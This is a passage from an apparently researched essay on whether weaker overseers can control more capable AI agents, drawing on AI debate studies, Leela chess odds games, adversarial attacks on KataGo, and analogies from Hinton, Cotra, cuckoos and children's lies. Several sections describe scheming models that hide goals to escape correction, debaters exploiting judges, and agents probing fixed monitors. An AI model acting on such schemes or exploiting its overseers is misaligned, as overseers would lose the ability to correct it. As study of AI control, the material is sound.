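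Another of their results casts doubt on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate as a panel. Judges with a correct minority answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with a wrong minority answer abandoned it only 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. An overseer who uses several AI judges should therefore avoid copies of the same model, though the mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

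Developers could also use debate to train AI systems. According to Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier work, training with a weaker AI judge has improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that training by debate reduced reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Engels and colleagues have tried to measure how well debate works as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows.

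### A checker that cannot exist

Computer science also has a proof that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

Their argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

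Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if P finishes. If P runs forever, the new program is harmless. We could therefore find out whether P finishes by running the checker on the new program. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

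The proof is correct, but it has little to do with intelligence, since even a superintelligent overseer couldn't build a perfect harm checker. The program that defeats the checker may be very simple. For example, a program could look for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and launch a missile if it finds one. Anyone who can determine whether this program is dangerous can also settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

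An overseer doesn't need to judge every possible program, though, because they can refuse to run any that they can't show to be safe, even if this means rejecting some harmless ones. The Linux operating system, for example, rejects small programs that users want to run inside its core unless an automatic checker can confirm that they will finish and won't touch memory they shouldn't. An overseer could also require an AI system to supply a proof that each program it writes is safe. A simple program can check the proof, even if the system is far cleverer than the overseer.

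Time limits also help. If the computer stops a program after an hour, nobody has to predict whether the program will finish, although the overseer still has to worry about what the program does in that hour.

This is much harder to apply to the AI systems themselves. Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers, and the result isn't in a form that makes its behaviour easy to prove. They also lack a precise definition of harm, so they can't state exactly what to prove. Insisting on proof could rule out the most useful systems, and Vinge's objection is that people will prefer a more capable machine to a safer one. Alfonseca's theorem leaves containment possible, but overseers who get around it by accepting only provably safe programs may have to do without most of today's AI.

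### When checking is easier than doing

Debate and interactive proofs are useful because it can be easier to check an answer than to find one. People seem to rely on this whenever they hire an expert, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that it is usually why hiring experts works. He thinks it often works because the buyer could have done each part of the job, or because the product is standard enough for other experts to notice bad work. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea of which treatments should work.

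Wentworth gives the example of his uncle, who works in the septic business and hired someone to make a simple app for tracking customers. His uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't tell in advance which developers were competent, and Wentworth suspects he still doesn't know how much better the app could have been.

Wentworth's critics point out that Tim Cook couldn't have designed an iPhone and no single person could have built a modern airliner, yet both work well. Wentworth replies that a leader only needs to be able to do any given part of the work, as he thinks Steve Jobs could at Apple, and that products made without such a leader are probably much worse than they could be. This is hard to test, because nobody can compare an airliner with a better one that was never designed. Even if he is right, an overseer may be satisfied with work that is good enough.

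People can easily judge some results without knowing how to produce them. One of Wentworth's readers suggested that President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the Moon and brought them back. He could have seen whether they succeeded without knowing anything about rockets. But Louis XV of France couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because doctors in his time had no standard test of whether a medicine worked. Today a health official can use a clinical trial to test a vaccine they couldn't have invented. People have become better at checking without becoming more intelligent, and overseers of AI might do the same.

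Safety is harder to check than success. A moon landing proves that the rocket worked, but an AI system that behaves well may be safe or may be waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm. To show that a system has no dangerous flaw, an overseer has to search for one or find somebody else with a reason to search. Debate is meant to provide that searcher, but people can miss flaws even when they look for them. Mathematicians have sometimes believed a faulty proof for years, and in Barnes and Christiano's experiments, dishonest debaters got past opponents who were trying hard to find the mistake.

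An overseer can limit a more capable agent to work they know how to test, such as writing programs to a precise specification. The agent could still be very useful, but the overseer would have to do without its advice on questions whose answers they can't yet test, including whether the next AI system is safe.

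## 2022 to 2026: people against superhuman chess and Go programs

An overseer who can't check everything an agent does might still start so far ahead that the agent's intelligence doesn't matter. Chess players can measure how large a head start that takes by playing at odds, where the stronger player begins without one or more pieces.

The blogger titotal's 2023 post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* used odds to test an argument about AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details because the amateur can't expect to win. Titotal is such an amateur, with a rating of about 1,100. The program Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3,549. The Elo formula predicts that titotal would score about one point in 1.3 million games against it with equal pieces.

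When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won two games out of four. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal drew a game, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

titotal played safe and traded pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set comes to 39. Stockfish without a queen has 30, which gave titotal 30% more. Once both sides had traded off their knights and bishops, the count was 27 to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with.

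titotal concluded from this that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, reached the same conclusion using AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. It predicted that if a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, losing the queen should lower AlphaZero's rating from 3,500 to about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably beat it.

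### Leela at odds

Games against a similar program have since shown that estimate to be far too low, at least in fast games. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, and volunteers have adapted it to play at odds. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on home computers, and according to his *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they had played a million games online by December 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) noted that for many enthusiasts an extra queen was not enough in fast games.

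Grandmasters struggled too. In an unofficial match in 2024, Leela played Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights, and each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares this with the record of an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, which had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in its knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

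Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, had played three matches against Leela by July 2025. He drew the one in which Leela had no queen and each game lasted a minute or two. In May he played 16 games against Leela without a knight, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, and won 1, drew 2 and lost 13. Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that this was better than the results of other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without a win. Nakamura expected an extra rook to make much more difference than an extra knight, but he also lost the match in which Leela had no rook, with 2 wins, 5 draws and 7 losses, as Kaufman describes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025).

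All of Nakamura's games were fast, which makes people blunder more. A slower and stricter test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, with prize money to make the players take it seriously. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the details. Each of the 19 players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela replied at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. In the 31 games that Leela began without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2,166, so its score was what a player rated 2,321 would expect. (Most of the opponents were under 24 and probably stronger than their ratings, so 2,321 may be too low.)

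Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 blitz games. Leela played without its queen and its opponents without one knight. Strong players did badly in the first 300 games, in which Leela scored over 86%, so Kaufman gave them an extra second a move. Several grandmasters still failed. The only winner was Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, who lost on the first day but finished ahead, 20 to 14. The next best, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32.

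### Playing the person

A standard chess program such as Stockfish roughly follows minimax, looking for the move that does best against the strongest reply. This works badly from a lost position. If every move loses against perfect replies, its method does little to favor a move that most people would answer wrongly over one that anybody could answer correctly.

Leela's odds versions use opponent modelling instead. Another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, explained in the discussion under Kaufman's post about the millionth game that Leela trains by playing up to about 400,000 games, a piece or more down, against networks trained to imitate human players. It learns how people reply as well as how to play, so it can look for strong moves that a human is likely to miss.

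For a while, though, Leela played odds games worse if it searched for too long. Suppose a quick search estimates that a human will fall for a trap 60% of the time. An ordinary search that continues longer finds the reply that escapes, then evaluates the trap as if the human will find that reply too. Leela then rejects a trap that would probably have worked.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a remedy. After examining the opponent's replies a small, fixed number of times, the program freezes its estimate of how often each one will occur. It can then analyse its own moves to any depth while the estimated chance that the human falls for the trap stays at 60%. Joshi compared the two kinds of search in games that Leela played without a queen against a fixed opponent.

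| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More search helps Leela only if the search doesn't assume an equally strong opponent. The gain against people was about 150 rating points, which is smaller than the table might suggest but still large for a change that didn't alter the network's knowledge of chess.

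Leela also keeps the position confusing. It avoids trades, even when it has to retreat a knight to a worse square, and aims for pawn structures that people rarely see. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, compares this to throwing paper in rock-paper-scissors against someone who favors rock. An equal could punish such moves, just as an equal could have punished Nelson. Kaufman adds that avoiding trades makes sense against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, which is titotal's trading rule applied to the side that is behind.

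Stockfish did none of this against titotal. After losing dozens of games to it at rook odds, titotal suggested that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish when giving odds, by choosing traps that an amateur would find hard to see.

### What extra time is worth

Leela plays quickly whatever the time limit, so a longer limit gives only the human more time to think. In blitz games that Leela started without a rook, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it performed like a player rated 2,909. In the slow games in Jerusalem it performed at 2,321, almost 600 points lower. But the opponents were different, and Leela Chess Zero reports that the odds versions tend to perform better against stronger players, because weaker ones accept the early draws that Leela allows. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it performed at 2,417, which reduces the difference to just under 500 points.

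Time matters this much because Leela usually wins by posing one problem after another until its opponent makes a mistake, and rarely by a single brilliant move. A master could solve most of these problems with enough thought. In the queen-for-knight challenge, people who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average. If a player has a 2% chance of a serious mistake on each move, the chance of getting through 70 moves without one is 24%. Halving the risk to 1% raises that chance to 49%.

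The players who won in Jerusalem made very few mistakes. Lichess scores a player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, and nobody won with less than 97%, while some players with over 90% lost. The winners also simplified the game to reach an endgame in which the extra rook decided the result and Leela had few ways to complicate play. A near-beginner who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess described doing the same in the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post. This player beat Leela on about the tenth try when it started without its bishops and knights. After some trades, Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check each one for danger before replying. An overseer who allows an agent only a few actions is likewise trying to make it possible to check each one.

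Some players tried only to draw. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur, blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth, for more than 100 moves in one game. In 14 blitz games against Leela, which played without a rook, he drew 5 and lost 9. Draws like these didn't help anyone trying to win Kaufman's prize, but the equivalent of a draw might be enough for an overseer who only needs to prevent a disaster.

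The clock seems to explain only part of why titotal won so easily. Nine wins out of ten imply that Stockfish without a queen played at a rating of about 720. In blitz, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person needs a rating of about 2,400, nearly the strength of an international master, to break even with Leela when it has no queen. Ten games give only a rough estimate, and the fast clock might account for 500 or 600 points of the difference. The remaining 1,000 or so seem to come from Leela being made to play without a queen.

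The online results probably make Leela look somewhat stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that people who start winning tend to move on to harder odds, while people who keep losing stay to try again. But this bias can't explain the Jerusalem results, because each player there played two games and the organisers chose the odds.

titotal was right that a large enough head start wins, and Leela does lose when it is missing enough pieces. But somebody who measured the necessary head start against Stockfish would have badly underestimated it. The rules and the missing queen stayed the same, and only the program's skill at exploiting people improved. An overseer who tests safeguards against an agent that isn't trying to exploit people could make the same mistake.

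A head start is also worth more to a stronger player. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway.

### The ring of stones

In Go, weak players found a way to exploit a program far stronger than any human. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest program available to the public at the time.

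The researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query the copy for its move in any position, but learned only from its own side of the games, so it became good only at beating KataGo. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo playing without lookahead. The researchers then blocked this trick and started again.

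The next attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

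The attacking program is terrible at Go. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, and those amateurs beat the attacking program. Elo ratings can't represent this circle because they put every player on a single scale, and somebody who knew only the ratings would have given the attacker no chance against KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attacker's method by studying its games. Playing on a public server without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. By contrast, titotal needed an extra queen to beat a superhuman chess program. Other people have since used Pelrine's method against several more of the best Go programs.

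Pelrine played without a computer's help, but a computer search had found the weakness. Go enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it this way before. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo had, and it required unlimited games against an opponent that never changed. An AI company has this kind of access to its own models, but a person who meets an unfamiliar agent does not.

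### Attempts to repair KataGo

Novices can learn to defend against the ring attack in a few minutes, but KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers trained it against the attack. From December 2022, they started a small share of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacking program soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against the retrained KataGo.

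In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences and trained new attackers against each. The figures here are for programs that examined 65,536 positions a move, though KataGo needs only about 64 to play better than any human.

By then, KataGo's developers had added many more practice positions, but the version from May 2024 still lost 56% of its games. As another defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a way to win and KataGo then learned to stop it. The final version could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but lost 42% of its games to a new one. The researchers also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual design was to blame. This program is weaker than KataGo and needs to examine about 32,768 positions a move to play at the level of top humans.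 It lost 78% of its games even when it examined twice that many. With less time per move, the defended programs did even worse, losing up to 92% of their games to new attackers.

Most of these attacks were variations on the ring. People who know the trick see little difference between the versions and defend equally well against all of them, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because KataGo trains only against opponents that play as it does. They also found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and can't legally take back what it needs.

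The defences did force attackers to use more computing power. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make it safe. In their experiments, though, attackers often needed only a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defence.

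A blind spot doesn't always let people win. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which a wall of pawns permanently keeps the stronger side out. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates the position as winning for the stronger side until a rule against endless play is about to end the game. People have known about this weakness for years, but Stockfish still beats them all because they can seldom reach such a position against it, and reaching one only gives them a draw. The ring in Go is far more useful because a player can create it in almost any game and win with it.

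### From the board to the world

In chess, both players can see that the queen is missing, and they agree on when the game begins. titotal admits that in a real conflict, secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side, and that nobody knows what would correspond to a queen. One reader objected that a clever AI would not let people discover a conflict until it had already won. But people could have a far bigger advantage than any in chess if they caught the AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers.

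Practising against a model of the opponent carries over to other contests better than having extra pieces does. Leela beat grandmasters after hundreds of thousands of games against imitations of people, and Pelrine beat KataGo using what a program had learned by playing an exact copy of it. This practice let both do far better than their playing strength alone would suggest. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes researchers on AI control, who expect a supervised AI to know little about the safeguards around it, to get little practice at beating them, and to be much worse off if they catch it trying. If they are right, an overseer can practise against a copy of the agent, as Pelrine's team did, but the agent can't practise against the overseer's safeguards the way Leela practised against imitations of people. An overseer loses this advantage by letting the agent make repeated attempts without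 consequences. The agent may also have learned a good deal about people from their writing.

That post still expresses doubt that AI control will work, partly because people would struggle to tell a confined AI's good safety research from research that only looks good. This problem doesn't arise in chess, where everybody can recognise checkmate.

KataGo was also unusually easy to exploit because it did not learn between games, whereas a human who lost two games to the same trick would become suspicious. Tseng and colleagues suggest that future programs could update themselves during an attack. An agent that can do this, or that detects a pattern, would be harder to beat twice. An overseer that is a fixed neural network could have the same weakness as KataGo if the agent it watches can test it as freely as the researchers tested KataGo.

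People disagree about what happens in settings with more options than a board game. A reader of *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* pointed out that perfect play gains nothing against a competent opponent in tic-tac-toe but a great deal in chess and Go, and that the trend should continue as the options multiply. Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't remove the blind spots from a program that plays one game with fixed rules, they will probably find it even harder with systems that act in the world. Both may be right, in which case a more capable agent would have more ways both to win and to fail.

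## 2023 to 2026: parents, children and other cases of the less intelligent in charge

People have far more options in family life than in any board game, and adults deal every day with children who know much less than they do. Geoffrey Hinton has used parents and children several times to explain what superintelligent machines could mean for us. His comparisons don't all support the same claim, though they sound alike.

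### Peas, candy and a tough adult

In May 2023, days after announcing that he was leaving Google, Hinton said that machines much smarter than us would manipulate us as easily as a parent who asks a two-year-old "do you want the peas or the cauliflower". The child doesn't realise he can refuse both. In the same talk, which Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* transcribes, Hinton imagined a two-year-old who makes rules for what his father may do. The father could probably follow the rules and still get his way. Hinton added that machines that couldn't pull levers themselves could get people to pull them, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In August 2025 his example was an adult promising candy to a three-year-old, according to Shibu (2025), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal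 Instincts’*.

The peas trick works because the parent chooses the options and the child doesn't know there are others. A ten-year-old would just say "neither". The child can escape the trick by learning that one fact, without becoming as clever as the parent. Likewise, an overseer who gets two proposals from an AI system can ask what happens if they reject both. But the parent has other tricks, and part of the parent's success comes from power rather than cleverness, since a child who saw through the question would still have to eat the food the parent bought.

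In the August 2025 speech, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton also said that the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", as quoted by Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. He therefore wants developers to build AI systems that care about people as a mother cares about her baby. In a December interview, Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he specified that he meant much less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent ones, which rules out an ordinary boss with a clever assistant.

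The five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, from Hinton's Toronto lecture in November 2026, illustrates a different problem. The child has to judge the adult's work and can't, even if the adult means well. A loving parent and a swindler could both get a five-year-old to approve a mortgage. Hinton wants the machine to care because he thinks supervision will fail, so the baby and the five-year-old are compatible examples. He had also become a little less categorical by then. Field quotes him saying there are "not many examples in nature" of such control, whereas earlier he had known of only one.

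### The child who hires an adult

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had already described the supervisor's problem in more detail in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021). She asks the reader to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a $1 trillion company. The child has no trusted adult and must hire somebody to run the company, invest the money and choose a school. There are no CVs or references, so the child has to rely on interviews and work trials.

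Some applicants are "saints", who sincerely want to help. "Sycophants" will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and "schemers" want the company for themselves. The child could ask each applicant to explain their plans, but would choose the plan that sounds best to an eight-year-old. Hiring whoever makes the same decisions as the child would give the company a chief executive with the judgement of an eight-year-old. A long trial could also fail, because the child would judge it by things like the bank balance, which a sycophant can inflate for a while, and a schemer can do good work until the trial ends.

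If every kind of applicant can pass every test, the child is effectively hiring at random, and the result depends on how many of the applicants are saints. Cotra describes a disagreement between optimists and pessimists that is largely about this number, and neither side's argument depends on the child becoming a better interviewer. Optimists think a model rewarded for honest answers to questions people can check will probably be honest about other questions too. Pessimists think training is more likely to produce schemers.

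The comparison leaves out some advantages that developers have. They shape their models through training, whereas the child can only choose among the people who apply. They can also make a thousand copies of a model, put each in a different situation and wipe its memory afterwards. But the child's applicants are human, and most adults are somewhat reluctant to rob an eight-year-old, while developers can't assume that a neural network has any such reluctance.

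The child in Cotra's analogy also has no legal protection. In most countries, a court would appoint a guardian for a rich orphan, require the guardian to account for the money, and punish theft. The child still could not judge the guardian's investments, but other adults could.

### How far a baby controls its mother

Hinton attributes the baby's success to biology. He told Zhao that evolution put a great deal of work into mothers, so that they can't bear the sound of crying, get hormonal rewards for being kind to the baby, and sincerely care about it. The baby hasn't outwitted anybody, because it has no plan and doesn't know that crying affects its mother's hormones.

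The baby's control is also narrow. It can get milk at three in the morning, but it has no say in where the family lives. If it screams when a doctor vaccinates it, its mother holds it still because she cares about it. An AI mother might likewise keep people healthy and safe while overruling them.

Even a devoted mother doesn't want everything her baby wants. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). A mother is equally related to each of her young, but a baby is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose another month of nursing would improve the baby's prospects by 3 units and reduce a future sibling's by 4. Natural selection favours mothers who stop, because 4 is more than 3. It also favours babies who demand the extra month, because the sibling's loss counts only half as much for the baby's genes, and half of 4 is less than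 3. Mother and baby conflict whenever the sibling's loss is between one and two times the baby's gain.

Trivers pointed out that a baby is too small to take what it wants by force, and expected it to use psychological tactics instead, such as acting hungrier than it is. Mothers should in turn evolve to discount some of the crying. So the baby gets its way most reliably when its mother's genes also benefit. An AI system shares no genes with us, so how much it cared about us would depend on whatever its training happened to produce.

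Evolution also had many generations to produce maternal care, and infants died when it failed. Even now, some parents neglect or kill their children. Developers can practise on weaker systems first, but they can't risk many failures with a superintelligence. Shibu reports that Hinton said at Ai4 he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct into AI.

Hinton expects that an AI system with the maternal instinct would keep it, even if the system could rewrite its own code. Most mothers wouldn't want to lose their maternal feelings, because they know their babies would suffer. This is a good argument, because an agent deciding whether to change its goals will judge the change by the goals it has now.

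But the argument applies equally to mistaken goals. Cotra describes a model that developers train to design medicines. It ends up with the goal of understanding physics and chemistry. It predicts that the developers would correct this if they noticed, so it hides the goal and works on medicines until they release it. If developers gave an AI system a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people, it might resist correction for the same reason that Hinton's AI mother would keep her love.

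### Objections to AI mothers

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist known for the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, also spoke at the conference in Las Vegas. She told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and that she wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection applies even if the plan works, since a baby has little agency. Hinton could reply that someone who can't keep control is better off with a mother than without one. He doesn't think we can keep control, because a machine much smarter than us could take over if it had that goal.

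Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He wrote on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of an idea LeCun had promoted for years. LeCun wants systems designed so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. The most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. He compared these guardrails to animal instincts. He also noted that people look after helpless creatures that aren't their own young, which partly answers the worry about genes.

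LeCun's plan differs from Hinton's in an important way because it includes submission to humans, which lets them correct an assistant's idea of kindness if people got it wrong. Hinton deliberately gives this up. He prefers mothers to assistants because "you can't fire your mother", as a critical column on TechCentral.ie quotes him. But submission helps only if people notice that something is wrong and know what to ask for, and Hinton's five-year-old supervisor doesn't. LeCun's plan also depends on building in the guardrails correctly, so both men need a way to give a machine a reliable instinct, and neither has demonstrated one for a superintelligence.

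The TechCentral.ie column also calls the metaphor sexist for assuming that care and self-sacrifice are feminine. Hinton's argument doesn't need that assumption, because fathers and adoptive parents look after babies too. Adoptive parents are the closer comparison to AI, since they care for a child who doesn't share their genes.

### Cuckoos, cats and fixed responses

Some animals benefit from the parental instincts of other species. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The chick pushes the host's eggs or young out of the nest, and at a week old it can call as loudly as a whole brood, according to *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls*. Reed warblers respond to it as they would to a brood of their own. Trivers's theory helps explain why cuckoo chicks beg so hard. Unlike a warbler chick, a cuckoo has no relatives in the nest to harm by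 taking too much food.

An adult bird is far more capable than a chick that can't yet fly, but it has difficulty ignoring the chick's begging. Begging cuckoos fool even magpies, which are among the cleverest birds. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* reports experiments in which 43% of the feedings that young cuckoos received after leaving the nest came from magpies other than the pair that had raised them.

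Adult cuckoos also exploit fear. The female's call may mimic that of a sparrowhawk, which eats small birds. In *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) played recordings to oriental reed warblers. The warblers left their nests more often when they heard the female cuckoo's call than when they heard male cuckoos or doves. A warbler that stays to check whether the hawk is real risks its life, so it does better to flee even if many of the alarms are false. An overseer's bluff could work on a much smarter agent in the same way, if the agent had more to lose by testing the bluff than by giving in.

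These tricks don't work on every bird. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) put a loudspeaker beside barn swallows' nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos mostly lay their eggs in reed warblers' nests. They expected the cuckoo's begging to make swallows feed their young more. But when they played calls from cuckoos that warblers had raised, both swallow parents brought food less often than when the speaker was silent. The swallows' own chicks were still in the nest, so the experiment doesn't show how swallows would treat a cuckoo that had the nest to itself, and they have occasionally raised one.

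Some cuckoo chicks can adjust their calls to suit their hosts. A Horsfield's bronze cuckoo normally grows up with fairy-wrens and calls like their chicks. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment in which researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos to the nests of another species, the buff-rumped thornbill. As they grew, the cuckoos' calls came to resemble those of thornbill chicks. They didn't need to understand thornbills to do this, and may simply have kept the calls that brought food.

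Less intelligent animals can influence people too. Karen McComb and colleagues recorded ten cats purring, both when they wanted food and when they didn't (*The cry embedded within the purr*, 2009). Listeners found the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant, even if they had never owned a cat. These purrs contained a high-pitched sound like a cry, and they seemed less urgent when it was removed. The researchers suggested that cats may be exploiting our sensitivity to crying babies.

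A cat can therefore get a person to do something, even though the person is far more intelligent. But this does the owner little harm. The owner still decides whether the cat goes to the vet, and can learn about the purr and stop responding to it. Birds also defend themselves when the harm would be serious, as barn swallows do when they attack cuckoos and throw out foreign eggs.

To use this method, an overseer would first have to find a fixed response in the agent. Evolution found the warbler's by trial and error over many generations, and developers could search their own models for one, as Wang and Gleave's team searched KataGo. They can't expect the weakness to remain in a new model, or in an agent that knows about it and can change itself.

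### Children's lies

The cuckoo's trick is instinctive, whereas a child who lies is trying to fool somebody who knows far more. *Detecting Deception in Children* (Gongola, 2016) describes psychologists' classic experiment on how well such lies work. A researcher puts an exciting toy behind a child, tells the child not to look at it, and leaves the room while a camera records. The researcher then comes back and asks whether the child looked, and many who looked say they didn't. Adults later watch short videos of the answers and decide who is lying.

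A 2017 paper by Jennifer Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas combined 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged whether 1,858 children aged 3 to 15 were lying. The adults were right 54% of the time, according to Palo Alto University's summary, *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*. They believed 63.8% of true statements but caught only 47.5% of lies, which is no better than guessing. Average accuracy in individual experiments ranged from 32% to 68%. Social workers, police officers and other professionals averaged 56%, according to Live Science's *Adults Usually Can't Catch Kids in a Lie*.

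Adults call 47.5% of lies and 36.2% of truths false, so an adult's accusation is very weak evidence that a child lied. If half the statements are lies, a statement that an adult calls a lie is one about 57% of the time. If the judgements are independent, a child who tells ten lies has only about a 1 in 630 chance of being believed every time. But a child who makes ten true statements has only about a 1% chance, so an adult who punished every child they suspected would punish nearly all the honest ones too.

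Adults do about as well when they judge each other. *In their own words* reports that in Bond and DePaulo's review of 206 studies, people caught 47% of lies and believed 61% of truths. The full analysis found no significant effect of the child's age, although in the five studies that compared three age groups, adults were more accurate with the youngest children than with the oldest. If being smarter than the liar helped a lot, adults should have caught three-year-olds far more often than they catch each other.

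This is good evidence that a less intelligent party can fool a more intelligent one in a short exchange. A possible reason is that the judges had almost nothing to go on but the child's face, voice and a few words. These may contain no reliable sign of lying, in which case greater intelligence wouldn't help much. A machine might find signs that people miss, but only if they exist.

The adults also had several disadvantages. Most didn't know the children, many interviews lasted only seconds, and nobody faced consequences for being wrong. They tended to believe what they heard even when they knew half the children were lying. An AI system that expects its developers to test it may be much more suspicious than these adults were.

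The researcher in the toy experiment knew from the camera which children had lied. Some researchers also ask the child to guess what the toy was. A child who says it was Buzz Lightyear has probably looked. An adult who can check the facts or ask a good second question is far more likely to catch a lie than one who only watches the child's face. An overseer who bluffs a smarter agent should therefore keep the bluff short and choose something the agent can't check. A false claim that a file carries an alarm may work if the agent can't inspect the file. A false account of a whole company, with staff, emails and invoices that all have to agree, gives the agent many more chances to find a mistake.

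### Rulers, owners and voters

Outside families, people often control others who are smarter than they are. In 1954 the US government withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The officials who made the decision couldn't have designed a bomb, but they had legal authority and could consult other physicists, including Edward Teller, who testified against Oppenheimer.

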